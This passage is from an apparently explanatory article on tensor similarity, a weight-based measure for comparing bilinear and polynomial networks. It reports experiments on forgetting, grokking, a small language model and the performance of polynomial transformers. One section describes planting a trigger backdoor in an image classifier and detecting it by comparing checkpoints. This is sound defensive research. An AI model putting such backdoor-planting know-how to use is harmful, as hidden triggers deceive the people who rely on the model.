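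3. Compute C = (L_A G R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G L_Bᵀ), which compares them with the factors exchanged.
4. Replace G with D_A (P + C) D_Bᵀ and repeat for the next layer.

The numerator of the similarity is the sum of the diagonal entries of G after the last layer, up to a constant that cancels. Comparing each model with itself gives the denominator. For the two one-neuron layers, P is 0 and C is 1. Each layer compared with itself has P = 1 and C = 0, so the similarity is again 1.

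This procedure averages within each layer but not over all orderings of the inputs to the whole tree, because that would destroy the tree structure. With more than one layer, it can therefore fail to detect that two networks compute the same function. For example, one network can compute the parity of four bits, again written as +1 and −1, by multiplying x₁x₂ by x₃x₄, and another by multiplying x₁x₃ by x₂x₄. Both return x₁x₂x₃x₄, but they have no first-layer product in common, so G is zero after the first layer and the final similarity is zero too. A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to scale, but networks with a low score may also compute the same function.

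### What Gaussian inputs have to do with it

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also choose M so that the numerator equals the average product of the two models' outputs on Gaussian inputs, meaning independent random features with mean 0 and variance 1. For one output of a bilinear layer without a constant, with symmetric interaction matrices A and B, this average is

2 Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ + Tr(A) Tr(B)

One can therefore compute the average behaviour over infinitely many random inputs without running either model. The trace term can matter. For example, x₁² and x₂² have a similarity of zero without it and 1/3 with it, because neither is ever negative. The recursion above omits this term. In a forum post also titled *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, the team calls its calculation a very tight approximation.

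Real images and texts are not distributed like Gaussian noise, so the team tested how much the choice of Gaussian inputs matters. They trained one-layer models to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different input distributions. For eight of these, the correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9. It was 0.61 for the ninth, which fixed the last number at −10, so many weights hardly affected the answer but still counted towards tensor similarity.

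The same problem could be much larger in a language model, where most possible inputs are meaningless. A commenter on the forum post raised this concern. A reply argued that sensitivity to random strings is an advantage, and also suggested basing M on the covariance of a chosen dataset. That would give more weight to realistic inputs, but the measure would then depend on data, which the method was meant to avoid.

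### Detecting a backdoor

In the most practical test, the team planted a hidden trigger in a one-layer bilinear network. They trained the network on SVHN, then continued training with a small black diamond in the upper-right corner of 10% of the images, all relabelled as 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%, so the attack could not be detected from ordinary accuracy figures.

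They compared checkpoints from before and after the change. The separation in the table is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them, so a higher number means a clearer difference.

| Comparison | What the inspector needs | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | Clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of the weight matrices | Weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | Weights | 0.24 |
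| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | Weights and the attacked class | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | The trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change better than the other methods available to someone who does not know the trigger. It was only modestly better than plain weight cosine, which the forum post calls "not a bad baseline". The post also acknowledges that choosing the output for 9 in advance "would be cheating". The team says that attribution could identify the responsible parameters and that these would mostly belong to the output for 9, although the output for 4 changed too.

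The test also requires a trusted earlier checkpoint, so someone who receives only the finished model cannot run it. Even with both versions, a difference between them does not show whether an attack or a harmless update caused it.

### Forgetting, arithmetic and text

A second SVHN experiment shows more clearly that the measure can locate a change. The team trained a network on the digits 0 to 4, added the others one at a time, then removed 9 from the training data and later restored it. Networks often lose an ability when the relevant examples are removed from training, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For the output that scores 9, the checkpoints formed two nearly orthogonal groups. One contained the stages before the network had seen a 9 and the stage after 9 was removed. The other contained the stages with 9 in the training data, including a control stage of further training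 on all ten digits. Cosine similarity of the weights and a standard comparison of the outputs showed this pattern much less clearly.

The team then trained another network from a different random start and calculated the change in its tensor from before it learned the digit 9 to after. Comparing the first network with this change also showed when the first network learned, forgot and relearned the digit. Weight cosine is poorly suited to this comparison because neurons in separate runs have no common order.

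In the third experiment, a one-layer network learned to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 113. Such networks often memorise the training examples first and learn the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. These similarities kept changing after validation accuracy reached 100%, while the network settled on the wave frequencies it uses for the addition. The measure detected a reorganisation that accuracy did not show, and the researchers could use the frequencies to identify independently what was changing.

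The largest test used a two-layer language model with 2,885,632 parameters, about 2.1 million of them in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The model used *bilinear attention* and had no bilinear layers of the kind described so far. Ordinary attention applies softmax, a function that turns relevance scores into positive weights that add up to one. Bilinear attention instead computes two sets of scores and multiplies them entry by entry. Each score is quadratic in the token vectors, and the product of the two scores multiplies the content to be copied, which is linear in them, so one attention layer is a polynomial of degree five.

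Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several distinct phases with sharp transitions. The other measures mainly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. One of them, which compared outputs on Gaussian inputs, should in theory agree with tensor similarity. The disagreement may come from layer-by-layer averaging, or from sampling, since a few extreme inputs can dominate the average of a high-degree polynomial.

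The team didn't investigate what the model learned at each transition. The forum post states that the method shows where networks differ but not what the difference is, and the paper likewise describes detection as better demonstrated than attribution. Finding readable parts may be the harder problem. A reply under the post states that the canonical form of Dooms and colleagues reduces the number of units in a network but leaves dense connections between layers, and that requiring features to be orthogonal makes it difficult to have both few units and few connections.

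### Whether multilinear transformers perform well

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues name the restriction to polynomial models as their main limitation, since it excludes most leading architectures. How much this matters depends partly on how much worse polynomial models perform than non-polynomial ones.

Replacing only the gated layers with bilinear ones raises the loss slightly. In a six-layer model with roughly 30 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues found a loss of 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU, a widely used gated layer, after the same number of passes through the data. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear loss. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same, at 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

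They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. They gradually made the nonlinear function in its gates linear over 120 million tokens of further training, until every gated layer was bilinear, then trained for another 280 million tokens. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than with ordinary further training, and the gap was still shrinking. The attention layers kept their softmax, so the complete model was still not a polynomial.

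In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) also tested bilinear attention. He trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text and compared how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Bilinear layers performed about as well as SwiGLU. The version with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data.

Riggs's own estimate is wider, from 15% worse to 10% better. Bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters, and the comparison assumed equal time per step, although softmax attention ran much faster with its optimised software. At the size of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, the polynomial versions did much worse. Riggs suspects the training settings favoured softmax at that size, so the better result at 500 million parameters does not show that polynomial models improve faster with scale.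 The models also normalised their queries and keys, which is not a tensor-network operation.

Bilinear attention may have an advantage on long texts because its calculation can be rearranged so that the number of operations grows as nh³ instead of n²h, where n is the text's length and h is the head size. It should then need fewer operations once n exceeds h², which is about 16,000 tokens for a head size of 128. Riggs gives a threshold of 1,600, which does not fit these growth rates. The drawback is that the matrix of attention weights can have a rank of at most h², while softmax allows full rank.

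### Later polynomial models

According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, interpretability is one of the least developed uses of tensor methods in this field, with only three substantive works. One is the study by Pearce and colleagues. Another is TensorLens, which writes an entire ordinary transformer as a single tensor. That tensor changes with every input, so it describes the model's computation on one input rather than its weights in general.

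The project proposal *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages* describes a model of an artificial language. Rules such as "alice" being followed by "sees" 70% of the time can be read directly from the model's weights. Some rules that link more distant words have a negative sign in the attention scores, but a second negative sign in the output weights cancels it, so a reader who looked at only one of the two matrices would get the rule backwards.

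Quadratic features can also describe conventional models. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders trained on the activations of language models, including Qwen 3.5. Each feature is a quadratic function, so it can respond to a curved region, whereas a feature in an ordinary sparse autoencoder detects a single direction. One hand-picked feature responds to years, and another to words related to the United States. Autoencoders with different constraints found the same subspace but divided it into different features. The evidence therefore supports the subspace more strongly than any particular set of features within it. Similarly, a bond's patterns can be well defined as a group when their individual coordinates are not.

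*Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) explains individual predictions of a polynomial transformer with 1.53 million parameters. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its attention weights are squared overlaps divided by their sum. With these divisors and the others in the model held fixed, each class probability is a polynomial of degree at most 200 in the strengths of the input words. The paper applies integrated gradients, which adds up each word's effect as all the words grow from zero to full strength. For an ordinary network this sum is an approximation, but for a polynomial of this degree 100 evaluation points give it exactly. The word scores added up to the difference between the probability and a fixed baseline, to within 10⁻¹³.

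Exact scores for the polynomial model identified the decisive words no better than a quick gradient calculation on the same model. Deleting the word ranked highest by the exact scores changed the answer in 44% of sentence pairs, compared with 43% for the gradient calculation. Testing the effect of deleting each word in turn did better than either. Integrated gradients on a softmax transformer of the same size achieved 31% to 32%. The polynomial model was no more accurate (77.5%) than one that ignored word order (77.8%), so the test is weak evidence of how well such explanations work when the relations between words matter.
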